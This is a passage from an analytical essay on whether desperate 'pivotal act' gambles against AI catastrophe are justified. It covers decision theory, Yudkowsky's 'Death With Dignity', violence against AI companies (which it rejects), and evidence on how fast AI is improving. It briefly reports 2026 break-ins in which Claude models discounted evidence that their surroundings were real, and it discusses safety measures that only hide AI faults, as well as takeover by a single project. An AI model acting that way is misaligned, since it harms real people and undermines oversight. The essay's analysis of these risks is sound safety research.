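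The curse is especially serious for desperate gambles. A group may overestimate its plan or underestimate humanity's chances without it, and either mistake can make the gamble look worthwhile. The groups most likely to gamble are therefore also the most likely to have misjudged the situation.

A group can correct for the curse without consulting anyone. It should ask what the action is probably worth if every other group has considered it and declined. Suppose the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. Each group should then act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two groups, or 1 when there are four.

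Few people can make such calculations, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest pooling information, holding a vote or following existing laws. They call the general idea the principle of conformity. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop combining DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They settled on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following year.

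The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If an agreement needs every country's consent, the most pessimistic country decides, and the world will reject some good agreements. A worldwide halt to AI development could fail for this reason even if every government cared only about the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. One reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Another is that other habits, such as deference to authority, may have made people act alone too rarely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, defends the dissenters and notes that people tend to mention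 the curse when they want to stop somebody else. The record of dissenters is still a poor guide to pivotal acts, because societies survive a mistaken leak and can learn from it, while a mistaken use of superintelligence might kill everyone.

### Betting everything more than once

Staking everything on a bet again and again leads to ruin, even when the odds are good. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a gambler who has $1,000 and is psychic enough to guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time. Once a day, the gambler can bet any amount on a flip, double or nothing.

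Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives the highest average result, about $57,700 after ten days. But the chance that the gambler has any money left by then is only 0.75^10, or 5.6%. The average is high because a gambler who wins all ten bets ends up with $1,024,000.

The Kelly rule maximizes the long-run rate of growth instead. If the gambler bets a fraction f of their money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth in the logarithm of their money is

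0.75 ln(1 + f) + 0.25 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.75/(1 + f) = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.5. A gambler who bets half their money each day never goes broke and has a 78% chance of being ahead after ten days.

Alexander thinks most new technologies are excellent bets because society can recover from the bad ones. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going well, there might be some fatal accidents, but the world would probably end up much richer. If they tried ten technologies like AI with the same odds, everyone would be dead in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

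A proponent of a pivotal act can accept all this and still favor the gamble. Under the Kelly rule, gamblers keep some money back for the next bet, but that doesn't help if holding back also means ruin, as it did for FedEx. A pivotal act is meant to be the last gamble. If the world otherwise faces a 5% risk of catastrophe every year, its chance of lasting fourteen years is 0.95^14, or 49%, which is slightly worse than a single gamble with even odds. But this comparison holds only if the act is the last gamble. Most proposed acts leave alignment unsolved, so somebody would have to gamble again when they built a stronger AI.

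Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of each step to a stronger AI from the danger of each month that an existing AI is in use. Spreading the bets over more time adds months without changing the number of steps, so it reduces the total danger only if people use the extra time to make the later steps or months safer.

### Whether risk itself counts against a gamble

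Some people would reject a gamble just because it is risky, even if its average result is better. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew examines what this attitude implies for humanity's future, using a theory by Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The theory replaces p, the probability of doing at least as well as some outcome, with R(p), where R rises from 0 to 1 as p does. For a moderately risk-averse person, R(p) might be p^1.5. A coin flip that yields either 100 units of something good or nothing is then worth about 35 units (100 × 0.5^1.5) instead of 50.

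Risk aversion makes no difference to the decision in the threshold model. If survival is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a plan with a chance p of survival is worth R(p). Because R always rises with p, even a very risk-averse person should choose the plan with the higher chance of survival, however risky it looks.

Risk aversion matters once something worse than extinction can happen. Suppose that a long happy future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and a long miserable future is worth −1. A gamble raises the chance of the happy future from 10% to 20%, but it also creates a 5% chance of the miserable one, perhaps because a cruel ruler gains control of the AI. The average value rises from 0.10 to 0.15. But for the moderately risk-averse person, the value falls from 0.1^1.5, or 0.032, to

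−1 + 0.95^1.5 + 0.2^1.5 = 0.015,

so that person should refuse the gamble.

Pettigrew reaches a stranger conclusion from the same theory. In one example, a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally bad miserable future has a probability of one in 10 million. The happy future is 100 times as likely. But with R(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million. A moderately risk-averse donor who wants to maximize happiness should therefore pay to hasten extinction. Pettigrew does not recommend this, and admits to not knowing what to conclude overall.

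One critic answered that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a one-in-10-million chance of a terrible future. The critic took this as evidence against the theory, because its main appeal is that it matches how cautious people choose. Pettigrew replied that maximizing the average also gives unintuitive advice about the very long term.

Pettigrew's argument about imposing risks on others is easier to accept. Eight climbers are roped together, and the leader has to decide whether to attempt a stretch where a fall would badly injure everyone. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. An AI project that gambles exposes the whole world to harm, mostly without consent. But the climbers can turn back safely, whereas cautious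 people have no safe option to insist on if humanity's present course is also deadly.

### When safety measures make failure worse

Caution can also be a gamble. In Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, three philosophers describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it will not prevent the fall. The bystander should refuse, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. The philosophers make the same argument about AI:

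1. AI safety will certainly fail at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when safety first fails, the worse the result will probably be.
3. Safety measures will probably postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

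Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They say that every safety measure depends on fallible people and machines, and that causing damage requires none of the great precision that perfect safety does. They also argue that chance would eventually give attack the advantage even if AI strengthened attack and defence equally. They think these problems also limit attempts to reduce the harm from a failure, although they concede that some measures could make failures both less likely and less severe, as handles on a rock face could for a climber's falls.

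Given these replies, failure is plausible but not certain. In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the same path, the chance falls to 8%, because each advance in safety protects every later AI. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model also ends when AI surpasses the best human experts, so it doesn't cover later failures. Still, it shows how safety measures could prevent a failure instead of postponing it.

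The argument has some force even if failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people. Suppose that an accident that killed 10,000 people would end AI development for good. Preventing it would save those people, but if this left more than a one in 800,000 chance of a later failure that killed all eight billion people, more people would die on average than if the accident had happened.

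The crucial question is therefore whether an early accident would prevent a later catastrophe. Let r be the chance that it would prevent one that was otherwise coming. Leaving aside the accident's own victims, a safety measure is worth having if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a larger fraction than r. A measure that cut it from 75% to 8% would reduce it by 89%, and few accidents could be that effective as warnings. But the argument is right about measures that merely hide an AI's faults until it is stronger, because they don't reduce the chance of catastrophe at all.

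The weak response to the break-ins of 2026 suggests that r is low for accidents that do little lasting damage. A deadly accident might have more effect, but people could also respond by patching the fault and continuing.

A LessWrong reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that they overlook Yudkowsky's main proposal, which is to stop AI development. A halt keeps the climber near the ground, so the third premise does not apply to it, though it could apply to a badly designed halt. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends, without giving people a chance to learn from weaker systems along the way.

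## Objections to desperate plans from people who expect failure

Yudkowsky's reasons for opposing wild schemes, even though he expects disaster, start from a view about how much any effort can change the odds.

### The logistic success curve

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 MIRI dialogue by Yudkowsky, is about a company that plans to fly trading drones in poor countries. Amber, an investor, fears that people will trick the drones into giving away money. Mr. Topaz, who runs the company, sees no problem because he doesn't intend to program them to do that. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, saying that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

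Coral answers that effort multiplies a project's odds rather than adding percentage points to its chance of success. If the odds are 1,000,000:1 against, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1 against. The chance of success would then rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, and both figures round to zero. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

Log odds are the natural unit for gains of this kind. If p is the chance of success, the log odds in bits are

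log₂(p/(1 − p)),

so adding one bit doubles the odds. The value of that bit depends on the starting point:

| Starting chance | Odds before | Odds after | New chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 2:999 | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 15% | 15:85 | 30:85 | 26% | 11 points |
| 50% | 1:1 | 2:1 | 67% | 17 points |

The graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Yudkowsky writes that he worked hardest when he thought humanity's chances were near the middle of this curve. He partly burned himself out and later let himself try a little less hard.

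One reader worked out when effort would behave like this. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds a threshold t, and that quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and scale s. The natural logarithm of the odds is then (m − t)/s, so each unit increase in m adds the same amount to the log odds wherever the threshold lies. But with a normal distribution, the same increase adds about twice as much when the mean is three standard deviations below the threshold as when it is at the threshold.

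A gain in the odds of survival can be worth having even if it rounds to zero. If humanity's odds went from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against, that would save, on average, about 32,000 of the eight billion people alive today. But few people would find that inspiring, a problem Yudkowsky later tried to solve.

### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity in a LessWrong post known as "Death With Dignity". He wrote that nobody was going to solve alignment in time, and that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested the achievable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity.

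The post's date confused readers, especially because the post ends by agreeing that it is all an April Fools' joke, or else a preview of what Yudkowsky might have to say later. Rob Bensinger explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the only jokes were this ending and the title, which announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The pessimism was real, although "0%" was not meant precisely. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* lists many uses of the phrase in Yudkowsky's conversations with other researchers, starting in November 2021. Some of his colleagues were less pessimistic. In a survey about a year before the post, five MIRI researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

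Most of the post is questions and answers. One imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky gives four arguments against this.

People who base their plans on an unlikely assumption lose touch with reality. Suppose a researcher's only plan takes thirty years, so they assume that AI progress will stall for that long. The researcher then has no reason to prepare for next year or to pay attention to signs that AI is still improving.

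Such assumptions also accumulate. Each time people meet another fact that would doom their plan, they can say they may as well assume it is false. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that five are all true is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. Yudkowsky writes that if the argument justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so exactly once, and that people who reason this way usually aren't counting. Coral had already told Amber that making such a bet more than once in a lifetime was "sheer madness".

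Plans in an untested field work less often than they seem likely to. Yudkowsky compares alignment to rocketry and computer security, where nearly every surprise is a bad one. He gives a plan that looks certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and he gives a plan that looks 40% likely to work no chance. He offers no data for these figures, and such a steep discount would rule out most cautious plans as well as wild ones.

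Finally, desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors answer every objection by saying that otherwise everyone is doomed, so the flaws don't get fixed. The schemes also take money and effort away from more realistic work. Yudkowsky applies this argument to lying. People who hide how bad things look may raise more money and keep the public calm, but nobody will believe them later, when a real opportunity appears and they need others to cooperate.

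The argument about harm is much stronger when a plan depends on several assumptions. Suppose that a plan adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if its assumptions hold, and that the chance is otherwise 1%. If the plan depends on one assumption with a 20% chance of being true, it adds 2 points on average, so it would be worth trying even if it eliminated the existing 1% chance. If it depends on five such independent assumptions, it adds only 0.003 points on average, and it does more harm than good if it reduces the existing 1% chance by even one part in 300. Yudkowsky's case against stacking assumptions is therefore strong, but it does not rule out betting on one carefully chosen assumption.

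### Whether despair could justify violence

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Some online commentators called the suspect an activist for PauseAI, a group that wants to pause AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence and said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server over about two years.

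Yudkowsky argued in response, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), that such violence would not save anyone, however desperate the attacker. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. If one researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity. Yudkowsky compares violence by someone certain of the danger to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails no matter how sure the parent is of the diagnosis. He thinks only an international treaty could stop every developer. States would have to back it with force, but people could predict that force and avoid it by obeying the law.

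He adds that violence damages the cause, because nonviolent movements succeed more often. Some readers doubted the evidence for this. One pointed out that violent movements that win, such as the American revolutionaries, get to justify themselves afterwards, and that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. Another, who had reviewed studies of protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire.

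Yudkowsky's main point does not need that evidence, because it depends on how easily the industry replaces people and companies. But it applies only to acts that leave other developers free to carry on, not to one such as melting every GPU, which would stop them all at once. His objection to that is that nobody knows how to align an AI that could do it.

A few people who accept violence can harm a movement that rejects it almost unanimously. *You can't trust violence* (2026) reports that people who worry about extinction have been solidly opposed to attacking AI companies. But a year earlier, its author had called the companies' security teams to warn them about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI who had disappeared after hinting at violence.

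### Being ready for unexpected good news

Instead of wild schemes, Yudkowsky proposes staying ready for good news. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because people kept facing their situation honestly until something turned out to be easier than they had believed, and then had the resources and good sense to take advantage of it. He calls such an event a "miracle". Bensinger explained that this means a good surprise that Yudkowsky's picture of AI did not predict, which need not be wildly improbable.

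In 2021 Yudkowsky wanted to assemble trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. He thought any such surprise might require a team like this, but he didn't know how to create one. Bensinger suggested recruiting physicists for their fresh perspective, and deciding in advance what evidence would show that a particular surprise had occurred.

Suppose there are twenty possible good surprises, each with an independent 1% chance of happening. Someone who stakes everything on one of them has a 1% chance of being right, while someone whose preparations would help with any of them has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of being able to use at least one. General preparation probably helps less with each surprise than a dedicated plan would, but in this example it would be the better choice even if it were only a tenth as useful.

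Yudkowsky's description of the worlds in which humanity survived is a guess, because nobody can observe them. MIRI's history contains one example of the pattern he describes. It turned to policy after the public proved more worried about AI than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky warns against counting on such luck, comparing it to rocketry, where misunderstandings usually cause explosions and hardly ever produce a rocket that flies perfectly on half the fuel.

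### "Play to your outs"

Yudkowsky's slogan discouraged some of the people he wanted to motivate. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), complained that it brings to mind terminally ill patients who have accepted death. Ladish's replacement comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly, so they should work out which cards could save them and play as if they will draw one.

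Ladish considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more hopeful mood. He thinks people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, for example by finding talented researchers or ways to slow the race, and he does not want them to bet on a clever scheme. He also qualifies the argument about stacked assumptions. Any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them without being confident of the rest, as long as the rest are not treated as settled.

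Several commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that the card game is a poor model in one respect, because Magic players know what is in their decks but nobody knows all the ways AI could go well. Suppose two of the 40 cards left in a deck would win, a 5% chance on the next draw. If every other draw loses, the player should give up all defence to make those two cards work. But if there is also a 10% chance that the opponent's hand is weaker than it looks, giving up defence throws away the better chance. Similarly, someone who pursues the only out they can see may ruin others they never noticed.

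Commenters also worried that if many people followed the advice without shared leadership, each playing to a different out, they would often work against one another. They argued that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do harm even if very few readers misunderstood it.

Ladish replied that the shortage of good plans worried him more. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism was making them less motivated. Ladish also said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, and a similar group might now get help from AI.

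One defender of "dignity" argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more sensible even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. Similarly, programmers who can't find a bug tidy their code, which makes the bug easier to find later.

### Whether log odds are a good goal

Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims in "Death With Dignity" but liked measuring progress in log odds, because it helps optimists and pessimists talk to each other. He imagined a great success in alignment research that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Each change is worth about one bit. Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Two people can agree that finding the first digit is worth 3.3 bits, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

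Log odds of survival can be a good unit of measurement but a bad goal. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants to maximize the probability of survival should favor work that would pay off if their pessimism were wrong, because the same gain in log odds would then raise that probability more. Someone who maximizes log odds has no such reason, because they value each bit equally whatever the starting odds.

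A pessimist might be 90% sure that humanity has a 0.1% chance, but think there is a 10% probability that the chance is 30%. Project A adds two bits only if the pessimism is right, while Project B adds one bit only if it is wrong.

| Project | If the pessimism is right | If the pessimism is wrong | Average gain in log odds | Average gain in chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% to 0.4% | No change | 1.8 bits | 0.27 points |
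| B | No change | 30% to 46% | 0.1 bits | 1.6 points |

Project A scores 18 times as high in log odds, but Project B adds six times as much to the chance of survival. This partly supports Yudkowsky's imaginary reader, who wants to focus on the possibilities where effort can succeed. About 97% of this pessimist's estimated chance of survival comes from the 10% case. But the pessimist can choose Project B without pretending that the 10% case is true, and the choice depends on general uncertainty about how hard the problem is, not on faith in one scheme.

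Another commenter showed that averaging log odds leads to inconsistent choices. If humanity's probability of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the overall chance of survival is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds is −8.3 bits, which corresponds to a chance of only 0.32%, so a person who maximizes average log odds would prefer the flat 0.5%. The goal was meant to keep people facing reality, but this person would also avoid finding out which of the two figures was true, because learning the answer would lower their average score from −7.5 bits to −8.3.

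Yudkowsky replied that the long-term goal is still to raise the probability of survival, and that log odds are for choosing what to do in the short term, while that probability is very low. He compared this to the Kelly rule, under which a gambler bets only a fraction of their money when more bets are still to come.

Whether the reply works depends on how much progress people expect. Suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival if nobody does anything more, and that a gamble will add or remove three bits of log odds with equal probability, leaving the average log odds unchanged. The chance of survival becomes either 0.8% or 0.01%, which averages to 0.4%, four times the original chance. Now suppose that later work will reliably add thirteen bits. Humanity then has an 89% chance without the gamble and an average chance of about 75% with it (either 98% or 51%), so the gamble is a mistake.

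Caution about log odds is therefore worthwhile if people expect to move off the flat part of the curve. But the second commenter replied that anyone who expects that should already think humanity will probably survive. If someone believes the chance is 0.1% with all future work included, log odds give them no reason to refuse the gamble. Their only reason to refuse would be doubt that the gamble is as good as it looks.

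## What evidence would show an intervention to be necessary or sufficient

Determining whether an intervention is necessary or sufficient requires comparing what would happen with it and without it. People who doubt that a gamble is as good as it looks have to make the same comparison. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency precisely as probabilities.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

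Suppose somebody intervened and things went well. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that things would have gone badly without the intervention. Now suppose nobody intervened and things went badly. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the intervention would have made them go well.

Let a be the chance of a good outcome with the intervention and b the chance without it. If two assumptions hold, then

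necessity = (a − b)/a

sufficiency = (a − b)/(1 − b).

If the chance of a good outcome is 30% with the intervention and 5% without it, necessity is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.30, or 83%, and sufficiency is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95, or 26%. Among 100 such worlds, 5 would survive in any case, 25 would survive only with the intervention, and 70 would perish regardless. If people intervene in all 100, 30 worlds survive, and 25 of those 30 (83%) survive because of the intervention. If nobody intervenes, 95 worlds perish, and the intervention would have saved 25 of those 95 (26%).

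Such an intervention is nearly necessary but far from sufficient. Melting the world's GPUs might be an example, since someone would still have to solve alignment afterwards.

Pearl's measure of necessity can be low even when a good outcome is very unlikely without the intervention. If an intervention raises the chance from 5% to 6%, its probability of necessity is only 17%. Pessimists can easily overlook this because they think a good outcome is very unlikely without any given plan. It may be almost as unlikely with the plan.

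One of the two assumptions is that there is no confounding, meaning that worlds where people intervene are otherwise similar to worlds where they don't. Suppose instead that half of all worlds have competent institutions and a 33% chance of survival, while the other half have a 2% chance. The intervention makes no difference in either kind, but people attempt it in 90% of the competent worlds and 10% of the others. About 30% of the worlds with the intervention survive, and about 5% of those without it. The formulas therefore give the same 83% and 26% as before, even though the intervention does nothing.

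The other assumption is that the intervention never destroys a world that would have survived without it. This is doubtful for a pivotal act that uses a dangerous AI. Suppose the act destroys the five worlds that would have survived without it but saves 30 others. The survival rates are still 30% with the act and 5% without it, but necessity is now 100% and sufficiency is 30/95, or 32%. When an intervention can destroy such worlds, the formulas give only the lowest possible values of necessity and sufficiency.

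Doctors can estimate a and b for a drug by giving it to a random half of their patients. Nobody can do this for humanity's transition to advanced AI, because it will happen only once. If it goes badly, there may be nobody left to record the result, and any survivors would not know what would have happened otherwise. According to Arbital, people would not need to argue about which acts are pivotal if they could put solid numbers on each one's effect, but Yudkowsky thought they were unlikely to get such numbers. People therefore have to estimate a and b from things they can observe in advance.

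### Chains and sums

An estimate also depends on whether the weakest part of a good outcome determines the result, or whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another.

Suppose the world scores 8 out of 10 for alignment, 7 for security and 3 for government restraint. If success requires at least 5 on each, the world fails. Raising government restraint to 5 would change that, but raising alignment to 10 would not. If success instead requires only a total of 15, the world already succeeds with 18.

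If success depends on a chain of conditions, each link is necessary, and none is sufficient unless all the others already hold. Repairing the last weak link would be useless without the others, even though whoever repairs it can seem to have saved the world alone. If success depends on a sum of contributions, no contribution is necessary if it is no larger than the surplus. With 18 points and a threshold of 15, the world could lose any one contribution of up to three points and still meet the threshold. One act can still be decisive if it is large enough, as Yudkowsky believes the fast-running researchers' work would be.

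To tell the two models apart, people would have to improve one part while the others stay the same. In a chain, most improvements have no effect but improving one particular part has a large effect, while in a sum, improving any part helps.

Accidents provide a similar test on a small scale. If safety works like a chain, investigators should find that a single failure was enough to cause each accident. In the Claude break-ins of 2026, the testers made a setup mistake, but the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Either a correct setup or a more careful model would probably have prevented the break-ins. This is evidence against the chain model for accidents of that kind, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence that could defeat several safeguards at once.

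### What to look for

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether the world needs a decisive act by a single project:

| Evidence | Result that would favour a decisive act | Result that would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's margin | The leader can overpower every rival before any of them catches up | Several developers have similar systems throughout |
| Speed of AI-driven progress | AI goes from helping researchers to far surpassing them within weeks | Progress accelerates over years |
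| Offence against defence | Cheap attacks defeat well-prepared defenders who have equally good AI | Defenders with similar AI stop the attacks or quickly repair the damage |
| Political response to warnings | Governments leave dangerous training unrestricted even after a deadly incident | Governments set binding limits and catch violators |
| Alignment of stronger models | Findings carry over to an AI strong enough to act, but only the leading project can use them | Findings fail on stronger models, or every developer can use them |

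Some of these results affect whether an act is needed, and others affect whether it could work. If alignment findings do not hold for stronger models, the act becomes too dangerous to attempt, even though the world may need it more. That result would favor a halt by governments.

By December 2026, only partial answers were available for three of the five. The best open models were three to seven months behind the best public closed models, AI seemed to help hackers more than defenders in the short term, and no government had set a binding limit on training. The evidence on the other two, speed and alignment, is more detailed.

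### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It estimated that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change from earlier estimates came from the choice of tasks, because the new set lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

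In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, and using Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag between leader and follower, the leader could handle tasks 2^(4.4/3.6), or about 2.3, times as long as the follower could. That is more than the 1.7 times implied by Mozilla's own doubling time, but nowhere near enough to overpower every rival.

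The pace seems fast but not clearly faster than forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra describes guessing that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached five, and Cotra decided the guess was too low. METR's 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

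#### What the horizon measures

Statistical checks support the trend more strongly than they support the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

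Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from crossing this easier range.

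A larger dispute is whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's data and 177 times the one implied by Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and nine minutes.

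OpenAI's own account is less discouraging. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. An AI that completes nearly half of such tasks can still have an 80% success rate only on very short ones. The 80% standard is more relevant to a pivotal act, because an AI that has to stop every rival without harming anyone else cannot fail half the time.

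AI also does worse where nobody can check its answers automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The gap between tasks that can be checked automatically and those that can't supports Kosoy's doubt that AI will speed up alignment research as much as Christiano hopes.

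#### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Time horizons measure what AI can do, but the case for a decisive act depends more on whether AI is accelerating its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

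The AI Futures Project responded by moving its forecasts earlier. Using METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect that sometime in 2027, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

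Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

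Google DeepMind has given contradictory evidence about whether AI is speeding up its AI progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) explains that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

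The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. But Kavukcuoglu spoke several weeks later and may have had newer models in mind. Both could be right if AI helps the company release models more often while each one improves less. A sustained rise in the slope of Google's index would support Kavukcuoglu.

### One update worked through

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings at Anthropic: that AI will soon take over AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (an intelligence explosion). He considers the findings strong evidence for the first but only moderate evidence for the second.

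An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies much more research labor, the labor increases the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the supply of labor is growing much faster than expected. But experiments also need computing power, whose growth had not accelerated. If computing power strictly limited research progress, extra labor would have achieved very little. The doubling of speed is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, though computing power could still become one later.

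Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone initially gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance, which is odds of 3:7, and thinks METR's findings are twice as likely if one is coming. The odds become 6:7, and the probability rises to 46%. If the same person also starts at 30% for AI soon taking over AI research, and thinks the findings are six times as likely if that is true, that probability rises to 72%.

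Suppose there is a 60% chance that the world needs a decisive act if an explosion is coming, and a 20% chance if not. Raising the probability of an explosion from 30% to 46% then raises the overall chance that the world needs a decisive act from 32% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) to 38% (0.46 × 0.6 + 0.54 × 0.2). Findings that brought some forecasts forward by more than a year therefore only slightly strengthen the case for a decisive act.

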